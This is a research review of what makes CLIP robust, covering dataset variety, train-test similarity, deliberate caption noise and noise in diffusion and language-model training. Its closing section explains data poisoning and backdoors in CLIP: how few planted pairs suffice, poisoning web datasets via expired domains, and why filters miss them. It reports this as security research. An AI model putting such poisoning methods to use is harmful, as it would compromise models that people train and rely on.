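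Mixing two datasets averages their directions. Suppose source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the standard test and 0.4 with the shifted one, source B has 0.6 and 0.54, and everything else is equal. Their slopes are 0.5 and 0.9, and an equal mixture has a slope of (0.4 + 0.54)/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.67. In this model, a mixture can never have a higher slope than the better source, because a ratio of averages lies between the separate ratios.

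Adding data sources increases variety but can make CLIP less robust to a particular shift if the new source suits that shift less well. This complicates the popular claim that diversity makes CLIP robust. However, a mixture avoids the worst result on each shift, which may matter more to a developer who doesn't know what images users will submit. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones.

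### Had CLIP already seen the "unfamiliar" images?

CLIP may do well on robustness tests because its training data contains similar images. Researchers designed ImageNet-Sketch and similar tests to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, but a crawl of the whole web contains plenty of sketches and may even contain the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those least like anything in that data.

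To see how much this resemblance contributed, they started with a version of LAION-400M that had about 200 million images after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left data that were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining data scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. A model trained only on ImageNet would score about 14% if it had the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

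Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead. But removing the sketches most similar to the test images leaves millions of others in the training data, and those may be enough for a model to learn how drawn lines represent objects. The same group tested this possibility in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), whose results considerably change the explanation for CLIP's lead.

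This time they removed whole styles of image from the training data. They hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The data left over from their earlier experiment were still at least 6.4% renditions. They then collected 57 million images that were almost certainly natural photographs and trained CLIP on those alone and, for comparison, on other sets of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, because several mixed photographs with renditions.

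| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs are unlikely to fix it. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages, which could account for some of its lead over the set without renditions. But the two mixed sets, which contain only clear photographs and clear renditions, did even better than the random sample.

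On shifts between kinds of photographs, however, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Exposure to art and drawings therefore cannot explain this part of CLIP's advantage. The obvious candidate explanation is that CLIP was trained on a wider range of photographs than ImageNet contains, but this experiment did not vary that range.

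In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs to have seen sketches or whether other kinds of art would do. They used smaller datasets that they could control completely, starting with ImageNet-Captions and some extra photographs, then adding images in other styles while keeping the total size comparable. They evaluated the models on sketches of a fixed group of classes, which all the models had seen in photographs.

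| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Clipart, infographics, paintings and quick doodles | 30.1 |
| Those four styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| Those four styles, and sketches of all classes | 44.3 |

Training on varied styles improves accuracy even on a style missing from the training data. Adding the four other styles but no sketches raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, about two-fifths of the gain from including every style. The rest of the gain required sketches in the training data. Some of the benefit probably comes from overlap, since clipart and doodles have a lot in common with sketches, and Kempf and colleagues found that some added styles helped far more than others. No combination of other styles was enough for doodles, which are very crude drawings.

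Adding sketches of other classes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut, in which it associates sketches with the few classes that appear as sketches in training. When they replaced these with sketches of things that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, leaving only 7.4 points that depended on sketches of the tested classes. A dataset that contains a style can therefore still teach the model little about it, or even mislead the model, if the examples in that style cover too narrow a range of subjects.

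### Do text, the loss or the architecture matter after all?

Later experiments mostly support Fang and colleagues' findings on language. For *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues built JANuS, a dataset covering 100 ImageNet classes in which every image has both a caption and a class label. Models trained on captions were never more robust than models trained on labels, and at larger sizes they were less robust. On these classes, a ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled images roughly matched OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million images.

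Feuer and colleagues name more data as the most reliable way to improve robustness, which seems to contradict the earlier work on size. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. They measure average accuracy on four shifted test sets, and this rises whenever a model gets better in general. Their own results for label-trained ResNet-50 models show how much the kind of data matters:

| Training data | Approximate number of images | Standard accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
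|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same, plus LAION images | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS mixture | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS mixture, plus more Flickr images | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |

The mixture and ImageNet each have about 1.2 million images, so size can't explain why the mixture beats ImageNet by 15 points under shift while trailing it by almost 5 on the standard test. The comparison isn't perfect, because the mixture has many more images of the 100 tested classes, but those extra images should have helped on the standard test too.

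Language may still contribute something to robustness when captions are informative, even if it isn't the main cause. Kempf and colleagues repeated their experiments with ordinary classifiers and found that variety of style made these more robust too, but CLIP had consistently higher effective robustness on the same images. Both they and Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Xue and colleagues (2024) as evidence that richer captions improve robustness. Feuer and colleagues saw hints of an advantage for captions above 400 million samples, but the public models of that size also differ in architecture, so the captions may not be the cause.

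Text and the contrastive loss clearly do help with another problem, which is that web datasets contain far more images of some things than of others. Wen, Zhao and colleagues, in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that this imbalance distorts CLIP much less than ordinary classifiers, whose accuracy on each class depends more closely on how common the class was in training. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at every step, so images of common classes constantly lower the scores of rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch. In ImageNet-Captions, a batch of 1,024 pairs covers only about 600 classes, and on web data a batch covers a far smaller share of the classes.

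Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by showing an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes at each step. Its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on template captions. More descriptive captions reduced the bias further and raised accuracy. These experiments don't measure distribution shift, so they don't conflict with the work of Fang and colleagues, but they help explain why CLIP can use web data in which some subjects are much more common than others.

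The newest evidence suggests that architecture also affects robustness. Feuer and colleagues compared two networks trained only on ImageNet. The older VGG-16 averaged 25% accuracy on sketches across three sets of classes, while the much newer VOLO-D5 averaged 55%. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) varied the architecture of CLIP-style models, training all of them on Conceptual 12M. Most current CLIP models use transformers, which compare every part of an image with every other part. CLIMP instead uses Mamba, which scans the parts in order and keeps a running summary. The better of its two versions averaged 35.2% over five shifted test sets, against 33.2% for the best transformer.

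Shabtay and colleagues take this as a gain in robustness, but they report raw accuracy, and CLIMP is also more accurate on ordinary images. Their results allow a rough check for the other version, which averaged 34.8% under shift. It scores 43.5% on the standard ImageNet test, compared with 40.7% for the best transformer. Nearly all of its lead under shift comes from one test set, ImageNet-O, where it is ahead by 9.7 points. On the other four (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch), it averages 31.6% and the transformer 31.5%. A model that is 2.8 points better on the standard test should be somewhat better under shift, so CLIMP shows no sign of extra effective robustness on these four sets. Its ImageNet-O score even exceeds that of a CLIP model trained on two billion LAION pairs, but this is a single test. All the image encoders had also been trained on ImageNet beforehand,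 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from web pairs.

### Variety without mismatched captions

These experiments vary which images and texts a dataset contains, but none of them sets the clean fraction η, the share of pairs whose text matches the image. They therefore don't support the conclusion that noisy data make models robust, even though the robust models learned from noisy data.

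The six sources that Nguyen and colleagues compared surely differ in η, because Wikipedia editors and shop owners writing alt-text have different aims. But the sources also differ in subject, style, wording and sometimes size. Any of these differences could explain why Wikipedia didn't outperform the less filtered sources, so the result isn't evidence that mismatches are harmless.

In a few cases, robustness rose when the training images became more varied, with no plausible increase in mismatched captions. Kempf and colleagues added clipart and paintings and captioned them using templates containing the class name, so nearly all of these captions fit. Accuracy on sketches rose by more than half. Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced photographs with renditions, taking both from LAION with their usual alt-text, and accuracy on renditions more than doubled.

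That leaves open how much harm mismatched image-text pairs do, and whether they do more harm on familiar or unfamiliar images. To find out, researchers have to keep the images fixed and change only how many have the right text.

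## What happens when noise is added to the training data on purpose?

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept a set of images fixed and gave a chosen share of them the wrong label or caption to isolate the effect of mismatches. They then compared models trained at each noise level. The journal version, *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), added a second kind of network, more image-text pairs and more ways of adapting the models. A little noise slightly improved the image features for some later uses, but it also made the models less robust to distribution shift and lowered their zero-shot accuracy.

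### Flipped labels and swapped captions

Chen and colleagues trained half of their models on ImageNet class labels, after changing 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels to a random other class. The other half were CLIP models, for which they swapped captions between randomly chosen pairs until the same share was wrong. They trained the ResNet-50 CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photos with captions. They trained the ViT-B/16 models, which are mid-sized transformers, on YFCC-15M plus Conceptual 12M, about 27 million pairs in all. They kept the number of images and passes through the data the same, so each added mismatch replaced a correct pair.

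Before adapting the models to anything else, they measured accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test. The CLIP scores are zero-shot.

| Model | No noise added (%) | 5% noise (%) | 10% noise (%) | 20% noise (%) | 30% noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 32.64 | 30.86 | 29.54 | 27.72 | 26.53 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 45.43 | 44.10 | 43.22 | 40.48 | 38.57 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 79.96 | 79.18 | 78.61 | 76.27 | 73.11 |
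| ViT-B/16, labels | 78.70 | 78.13 | 77.19 | 74.67 | 68.12 |

Every increase in noise lowered accuracy. The ResNet-50 CLIP model lost 1.8 points with 5% of the data swapped, about a twentieth of its accuracy, and 6.1 points with 30% swapped, nearly a fifth. Its accuracy fell fastest with the first swaps, and going from 20% to 30% lowered it by only another 1.2 points. The label-trained models lost little accuracy at first and more as the noise increased.

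Chen and colleagues conclude that the ViT tolerates noise less well than the ResNet. This is clear for the models trained on labels, where the ViT lost 10.6 points with 30% noise and the ResNet lost 6.9. It is less clear for CLIP, because the ViT lost slightly more points than the ResNet but a smaller share of its accuracy (15% against 19%), and it was trained on nearly twice as many pairs.

### Better in-domain, worse out-of-domain

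To test the image features on their own, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on correctly labelled images. They used 14 datasets for the in-domain tests, including flowers, pets, cars, satellite pictures, tissue samples and sentences turned into images. Many of these look nothing like ImageNet or Flickr photos. "In-domain" means only that each probe was trained and tested on images from the same dataset.

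On all 14 datasets, ResNet-50 models pre-trained with 5% or 10% added noise were more accurate than the model pre-trained with none, whether they learned from labels or captions. Accuracy fell again with more noise. The ViT models showed the same pattern on average, and it held when the probes were trained on as little as a tenth of the available images.

For the out-of-domain tests, Chen and colleagues trained the probe on one kind of image and tested it on others. DomainNet has images of 345 classes in several styles. They trained on its 120,906 photographs or its 48,212 sketches and tested on the styles they had left out, such as paintings and clipart. For the CLIP models, they also trained probes on ImageNet and tested them on six sets of images that differ from it: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and a set of video frames. Average accuracy on these tests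 fell at 5% noise and kept falling as noise increased.

With the same probe, the model with 5% noise did better than the model with none on new images from the dataset the probe was trained on, but worse on the same classes in another style. A model with higher standard accuracy and lower accuracy under shift has lower effective robustness by definition, so this is direct evidence that mismatches reduce robustness. At 20% or 30% noise, both accuracies fall, so the direction of the changes alone doesn't show whether effective robustness also falls.

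The in-domain gains are probably small. Chen and colleagues also built object detectors and segmentation models on the label-trained ResNet-50 and tested them on COCO using average precision, which measures how well a model finds objects and how accurately it locates them. With 5% noise, their four methods gained 0.1 to 0.5 points over scores of 31 to 39. With 30% noise, they lost 0.6 to 1.3 points. Differences of a tenth of a point could easily be chance, so the agreement across many datasets is better evidence of a real gain than any single score.

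Most users adapt more of a model than a linear probe does. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. When Chen and colleagues used it on the ViT models, slight noise still improved in-domain performance and hurt out-of-domain performance, but both effects were smaller than with linear probes. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, shrank them further. They almost disappeared for ResNet-50, but a clear gap remained for the larger ViT. Fine-tuning presumably overwrites some of what the model learned from the bad pairs. That offers little help to people who use CLIP zero-shot, since they don't tune it.

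### Singular values as an explanation

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the features. They ran a dataset's images through the frozen encoder and put the results in a table, with one row per image and one column per feature. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which these feature vectors extend. Each direction has a singular value, σ, which is large if the vectors extend far in that direction. If a few values are much larger than the rest, most of the information lies in a few directions.

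They summarised the values in two numbers. The singular value entropy measures how evenly the features use the available directions:

$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j}$$

Here *D* is the number of features, and *p*ᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to direction *i*. The second number, the largest singular value ratio, depends only on the biggest share:

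$$\text{LSVR} = -\ln \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j}$$

The name is misleading because the minus sign makes this "ratio" go up when the largest singular value becomes less dominant. Three invented encoders, each with four features, illustrate how the value changes.

| Singular values | Largest share | SVE | LSVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
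| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The noisier models resembled the second row more than the first. Their largest singular value was smaller and many of the middle ones were larger, so entropy rose with noise. Chen and colleagues write in their text that the ratio rises with noise, but in a figure caption they write that it drops. The text is right, because a smaller share for the largest value gives a higher ratio under the formula.

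The proposed explanation is that the network spreads its features over more directions to fit wrong labels, and a probe can use the extra directions to separate new classes. Past 10% noise, on this account, the extra directions mostly encode the errors. Meanwhile, the dominant direction, which earlier research had linked to how well features transfer between domains, gets weaker, and accuracy under shift falls.

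Chen and colleagues set the noise level themselves and kept the images the same, which is good evidence that noise causes the changes in accuracy. The evidence for the singular-value explanation is only correlational. Noise changed both the features and accuracy, but the change in features may not have caused the change in accuracy. Entropy also keeps rising after in-domain accuracy starts to fall, so a high value can go with either good or bad features. As the example shows, flattening the singular values raises both numbers together. In the explanation, one accounts for the gain and the other for the harm, although they often measure the same change. NMTune, a tuning method Chen and colleagues designed to reshape the singular values, did improve accuracy, but it also changes several other things about the features.

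### How far these results reach

In the caption experiments, 0% noise means no *added* noise; Flickr titles and web alt-text already contain many mismatches. If 5% of the original captions were wrong, swapping another 5% at random would bring the total to about 9.8%, and swapping 30% would bring it to 33.5%. Because the experiments add noise to an already noisy dataset, they can't show whether a CLIP model trained on perfectly matched captions would gain anything from a few errors. The ImageNet experiments start with cleaner data, though ImageNet has some wrong labels too.

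Random swaps also only roughly resemble the errors on real web pages. Chen and colleagues tested a less random kind of error by mislabelling only ImageNet images whose classes correspond to classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, at rates of up to 10%. Slight noise still improved in-domain accuracy, but accuracy began to fall at a lower noise level on tasks that involved the affected classes than on unrelated tasks. Out-of-domain accuracy got worse throughout. The experiment used labels, so confusing captions may not have the same effect.

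Scale is another limit. The largest set had about 27 million pairs, less than a fiftieth of what Google used for ALIGN. The journal version found the same pattern from about 1 million images to 27 million pairs, which is encouraging, but it changed the network and the kind of supervision along with the dataset size. No one appears to have repeated the caption experiment with hundreds of millions of pairs. Doing so would be expensive because it needs a separate pre-training run for each noise level.

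In *From Pretraining to Pathology*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2025) extended this work to medical images. They again pre-trained models on ImageNet with up to 30% wrong labels, then used linear probes to test them on tissue samples, skin lesions and chest X-rays. They report that noise made the models worse on these tasks, and that the features had lower skewness and kurtosis, meaning that their values were less lopsided and had fewer extremes. That would fit a network with fewer features that respond strongly to a small number of images, but this evidence is also correlational.

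This seems to conflict with the earlier gains, because tissue samples were among the 14 in-domain datasets. Sun and colleagues used a different collection, Camelyon17, whose images come from several hospitals. Differences between hospitals may create a distribution shift, and noise hurt performance under such shifts in the earlier results.

### "Catastrophic inheritance"

Hao Chen, who led the noise experiments, uses them to argue for a wider concern in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the term "catastrophic inheritance" for harm to downstream users caused by flaws in the pre-training data. These flaws include mismatched and duplicated samples, test questions leaked into the training data, subjects with too few examples, and toxic content. The paper's examples range from image generators that learned from abuse material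 to vulnerabilities that attackers plant in training data.

They define the harm as

$$CI = g\big(\mathcal{D}_{\text{down}},\; f(\mathcal{D}_{\text{up}}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{A}_{\text{up}}),\; \mathcal{A}_{\text{down}}\big)$$

where *f* is the model that results from pre-training a network 𝓜 on data 𝒟 with method 𝒜 ("up"), and *g* is the harm after someone adapts it with their own data and method ("down"). Since they don't specify *f* or *g*, nobody can calculate anything from this. It is a way of saying that the same flaw can matter a lot or very little depending on how people use the model, which the comparison of linear probes with full fine-tuning supports.

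The 5% random swaps did not harm CLIP enough to be called "catastrophic", but the experiments show how a flaw can go unnoticed. A developer who compares two models on in-domain data might well choose the one trained on noisier data and discover its weakness only when users submit different kinds of images. Chen, Raj and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may hide inherited flaws without removing them. If so, the small gaps after full fine-tuning are less reassuring than they look, because the tests may not cover the flaws that remain.

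### Image generators

Some of the same researchers found that image generators benefit from slight noise in their training data, even without a later tuning stage. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a class name or caption. They changed 2.5% to 20% of the labels in ImageNet, or swapped the same share of captions in Conceptual Captions.

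The researchers judged the models mainly by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. A lower score is better. Models trained on data with up to 7.5% added noise, which they call "slight", had better FID scores and produced more varied images than models trained on the original data. Their images also matched the captions slightly better, as measured by CLIP scores. With more noise, nearly all the measures worsened, although some remained better than those of the model with no added noise. The benefit remained when the researchers tuned the models to follow outlines or object shapes. It also appeared in other types of diffusion model, and when GPT-4 altered the captions instead of the researchers swapping them at random.

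Their explanation is that a generator trained on a limited set of images tends to stay too close to them, and unreliable conditions push it to cover more of the space of possible images. They proved a version of this for a simple case in which each class is a round cluster of points and small random changes to the label's vector, of size γ, stand in for noise. The gain, as the reduction in squared distance between the generated and true distributions, is then at least of order

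$$\frac{\gamma^2 d}{n_k}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n*ₖ the number of training images in the class. The proof only works if γ is at most of order 1/√*n*, with *n* the size of the largest class. If all classes have *n* images and γ is as large as allowed, the guaranteed gain is of order *d*/*n*². Ten times as many images per class would make it a hundred times smaller. The actual gain could be larger, but the theorem gives no reason to expect much benefit from noise in very large datasets.

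Chen, Han and colleagues then tried to get the benefit without adding wrong captions, by adding small random numbers to the vector of every label or caption during training. For one type of model, this improved FID from 9.44 to 6.91 when trained on ImageNet and from 19.85 to 17.93 when trained on Conceptual Captions. In a direct comparison on ImageNet, it worked better than corrupting a fixed share of the labels. A developer who wants the benefit therefore has no reason to keep mismatched pairs.

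### Random text in language-model data

Web text for language models contains gibberish too, for instance when software decodes a page wrongly. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* by adding sequences of random tokens (the word pieces that language models read) to about 8 billion tokens of normal text. They then trained versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, on text with 1%, 5% or 20% gibberish.

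Next-token loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next word piece. On clean text, it rose by only 0.2% when the training data contained 5% gibberish and by about 1% with 20%. On articles from Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv, models trained with added noise even had slightly lower loss than the model trained without it. In image models, by contrast, added noise hurt performance under distribution shift.

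Ru and colleagues warn that random noise can harm downstream tasks, citing an accuracy drop of about 1.5 points, but their results support this only in part. They trained simple classifiers on the models' features for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy with linear classifiers was 71.2% for the clean model, 71.3% with 1% noise, 71.1% with 5% and 71.3% with 20%, so ordinary random noise made no visible difference. The drop came from a model trained with noise whose tokens clustered in a narrow part of the vocabulary, which scored 69.8%. With a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, that model scored 71.1%, within a tenth of a point of the clean model.

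Clustered noise can do worse things to larger models. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, studied training collapse, in which a model's loss shoots up and doesn't recover. They trained language models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. None of the runs on clean text collapsed. With noise, the outcome depended on several details:

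- Noise drawn from only five different tokens caused more collapses than noise from the whole vocabulary. Which five tokens they were made almost no difference.
- Inserting noise between the real tokens did more harm than overwriting them.
- Deeper models collapsed much more often, while wider ones were only slightly less stable. A model with 35 layers collapsed in 15% of runs, or three out of 20, with just 5% noise.

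Zhang and colleagues point out that Ru and colleagues saw no collapses because they drew their noise from the full vocabulary. Model depth also matters, since GPT-2's small version has only 12 layers. Five-token noise resembles some material on the web, such as the long strings of digits and letters that identify files.

Collapse also depends partly on model design. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 540 million parameters on data that were 70% noise, and all 20 runs collapsed. After they added a step that keeps the numbers inside the attention layers from growing too large, none did. Even among runs that avoided collapse, the models trained on clean text had the lowest loss on clean text, so the noise was still harmful.

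### Why a benefit in one setting may not carry over

After a few random tokens, a language model can distinguish gibberish from English and adjust its predictions, leaving those for normal text almost unchanged. The theory that Ru and colleagues offer for their results relies on this by assuming that noise and clean text never overlap. Swapped captions break that assumption because the image and caption are each normal, so neither one on its own shows that the pair is wrong.

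If a share *e* of the answers is wrong and the model can't tell which, the best it can learn from the data is a mixture:

$$q(\text{answer}\mid\text{input}) = (1-e)\,p(\text{answer}\mid\text{input}) + e\,r(\text{answer})$$

Here *p* is the distribution the model would have learned from clean data, and *r* is the distribution of the random answers. Liu and Jin (2026) give a good example in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, though they analyse it differently. They also trained GPT-2 with random tokens, but used them to replace the correct next token in normal text. With half of the answers wrong, the model should give each correct token half the probability it would after clean training, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, an increase of 0.72.

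Liu and Jin call this a modest increase. It means the model's uncertainty rose from about that of choosing among 18 equally likely tokens to that of choosing among 36. Ru and colleagues saw far less damage from 20% noise mainly, it seems, because their noise was recognisable.

The effect of such a mixture depends on how people use the model. A classifier outputs only the most likely answer. If half of ImageNet's labels are wrong but the errors are spread over the 999 other classes, the right class still has a probability of about 50%, against 0.05% for each of the others. A generator, by contrast, samples from the whole mixture, including the errors. Liu and Jin trained both kinds of model and used a separate classifier to check whether each generated image showed the requested class.

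| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 images of the requested class (%) | CIFAR-100 images of the requested class (%) | CIFAR-10 classifier accuracy (%) | ImageNet classifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1 | 65.2 | 95.3 | 73.8 |
| 9% | 84.2 | 54.3 | 95.1 | 73.5 |
| 23% | 69.9 | 38.9 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| 33% | 57.9 | 30.4 | 89.2 | 73.7 |
| 50% | 40.6 | 17.0 | 85.4 | 74.8 |

The CIFAR-10 generator mostly reproduced the errors in its data. If it had reproduced them exactly, 9% wrong labels would have lowered its score from 94.1% to about 86%, and 50% would have lowered it to about 47%. The actual scores were somewhat lower. FID stayed fairly stable because it doesn't penalize a good picture of a cat when the user asked for a dog.

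This makes the reported benefit for generators look less general. Chen, Han and colleagues found better agreement between captions and images only with slight noise, and Liu and Jin's lowest noise level was above that range. Chen, Han and colleagues also generated images with a common technique that exaggerates the caption's influence, which may have made up for a weaker link between captions and images.

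The classifier results conflict more sharply. With 30% wrong labels, Chen, Wang and colleagues' ViT lost 10.6 points on ImageNet, while Liu and Jin's lost nothing with 50%. One reason is that Liu and Jin trained for longer when they added noise, so the model saw as many correct labels as it would have without noise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they report similar robustness without the extra training. Another possible reason is that they introduced errors dynamically during training. If that means a new random draw each time an image appears, the model can't memorise a fixed wrong label. Chen and colleagues' ViT saw the same wrong labels 300 times. Web captions are more like Chen and colleagues' labels, because a bad caption stays the same every time the model sees it.

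The amount of data matters too. With 50% wrong labels, Liu and Jin's classifiers lost 11.5 points on a 10-class subset of ImageNet and 18.6 points on a 100-class subset, but lost nothing on the full dataset. Random errors can apparently average out in large datasets when they don't in smaller ones, although the number of classes also changed. The losses and small in-domain gains that Chen and colleagues measured with 15 to 27 million pairs therefore don't show what would happen with billions of pairs.

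Averaging only works when the errors aren't systematic. If web pages regularly pair a certain kind of image with the same wrong text, *r* is no longer the same for every image, and the wrong answer can become the most likely one. More data of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in that answer.

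## What can a few deliberately false pairs do to a model?

Random caption errors do limited damage because their effects partly cancel. One swap might pull a photo of a dog towards a caption about a bridge, while another pulls a different dog towards a caption about a wedding. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, swapping about 750,000 captions lowered a CLIP model's accuracy by only 1.8 points. An attacker can use the same wrong association in every false pair, so that the errors add up. Carlini and Terzis showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) that a handful of such pairs can be enough for the model to learn the association.

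### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Planting false examples in training data is called data poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, such as a certain photo of a deer that it should label as a truck. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong answer for any image that contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. The model works normally on everything else, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis attacked had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy. Measuring effective robustness wouldn't reveal a backdoor either, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

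The overall noise rate is a poor measure of this risk. Even if planted pairs are only one in ten thousand of the dataset, they are the model's only evidence of what the trigger means when no other image contains it, so there are no correct examples to offset them.

The same thing can happen by accident if an error repeats often enough. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found 798 similar images of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. They searched two trained models for a trigger for this caption and recovered the cake pattern from both. When they pasted the pattern onto ImageNet test images, it fooled their own model 92% of the time and a publicly released one 99% of the time. The search looks for patterns that fool the model, so these figures probably overstate how often the original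 cake picture would fool the models.

### How few pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and on 15 million Flickr pairs. In targeted poisoning, the attack succeeds if the model gives a chosen image the attacker's label out of 1,000 possible labels. This worked 40% of the time with three planted pairs among the 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 among the 15 million. Backdoors needed more planted pairs, with about 300 in Conceptual Captions (0.01%) giving a 50% success rate in zero-shot classification.

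Targeted poisoning affected linear probes whenever it affected zero-shot classification, but some backdoors worked only in zero-shot use. Larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

Earlier attacks on classifiers trained with labels needed to alter about 1% of the data on average, a hundred times the share in the backdoor experiment. Some of this gap reflects the attackers' freedom to change CLIP's captions, rather than a weakness of contrastive training. The earlier attacks kept every label correct so that human reviewers wouldn't notice. Changing captions is realistic, though, when nobody reviews web captions by hand.

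### Can an outsider change a published dataset?

These experiments assumed that an attacker could get false pairs into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether that was realistic in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The datasets list web addresses for their images, and some of the domain names in those addresses have expired. Anyone who buys one of these domains can choose the images that future users of the dataset will download from it. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

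To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains for each one and recorded the requests. They returned error messages instead of images and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images without changing the captions. The model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

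Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this. In Conceptual Captions, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator whose site returned an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, around 180 million images had changed since the dataset's release, but they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, published cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check protects users who turn it on against later substitutions, but it also rejects many harmless images that a website has resized or compressed again. Of the original 3.3 million Conceptual Captions images, 2.9 million were still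 online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Hashes don't protect against false pairs that were already on the web when the maintainers collected the data.

### Why ordinary quality filters miss planted pairs

Dataset makers often check how well an image fits its text, as LAION did with CLIP scores. This check covers only the image online at the time, so it doesn't protect against someone replacing the image later.

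Filtering after the download is not reliable either. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) tested a similarity filter on a million pairs, of which 0.005% were planted for each target. They set the filter's threshold using knowledge of which pairs were false, an advantage a real filter would not have. Removing 75% of the planted pairs also removed 16% of the clean ones, and removing 85% also removed 23%. In both cases, enough planted pairs remained for the attack to succeed more than half the time. The similarity scores came from a model being trained on the poisoned data, so a separate, clean CLIP model might have done better.

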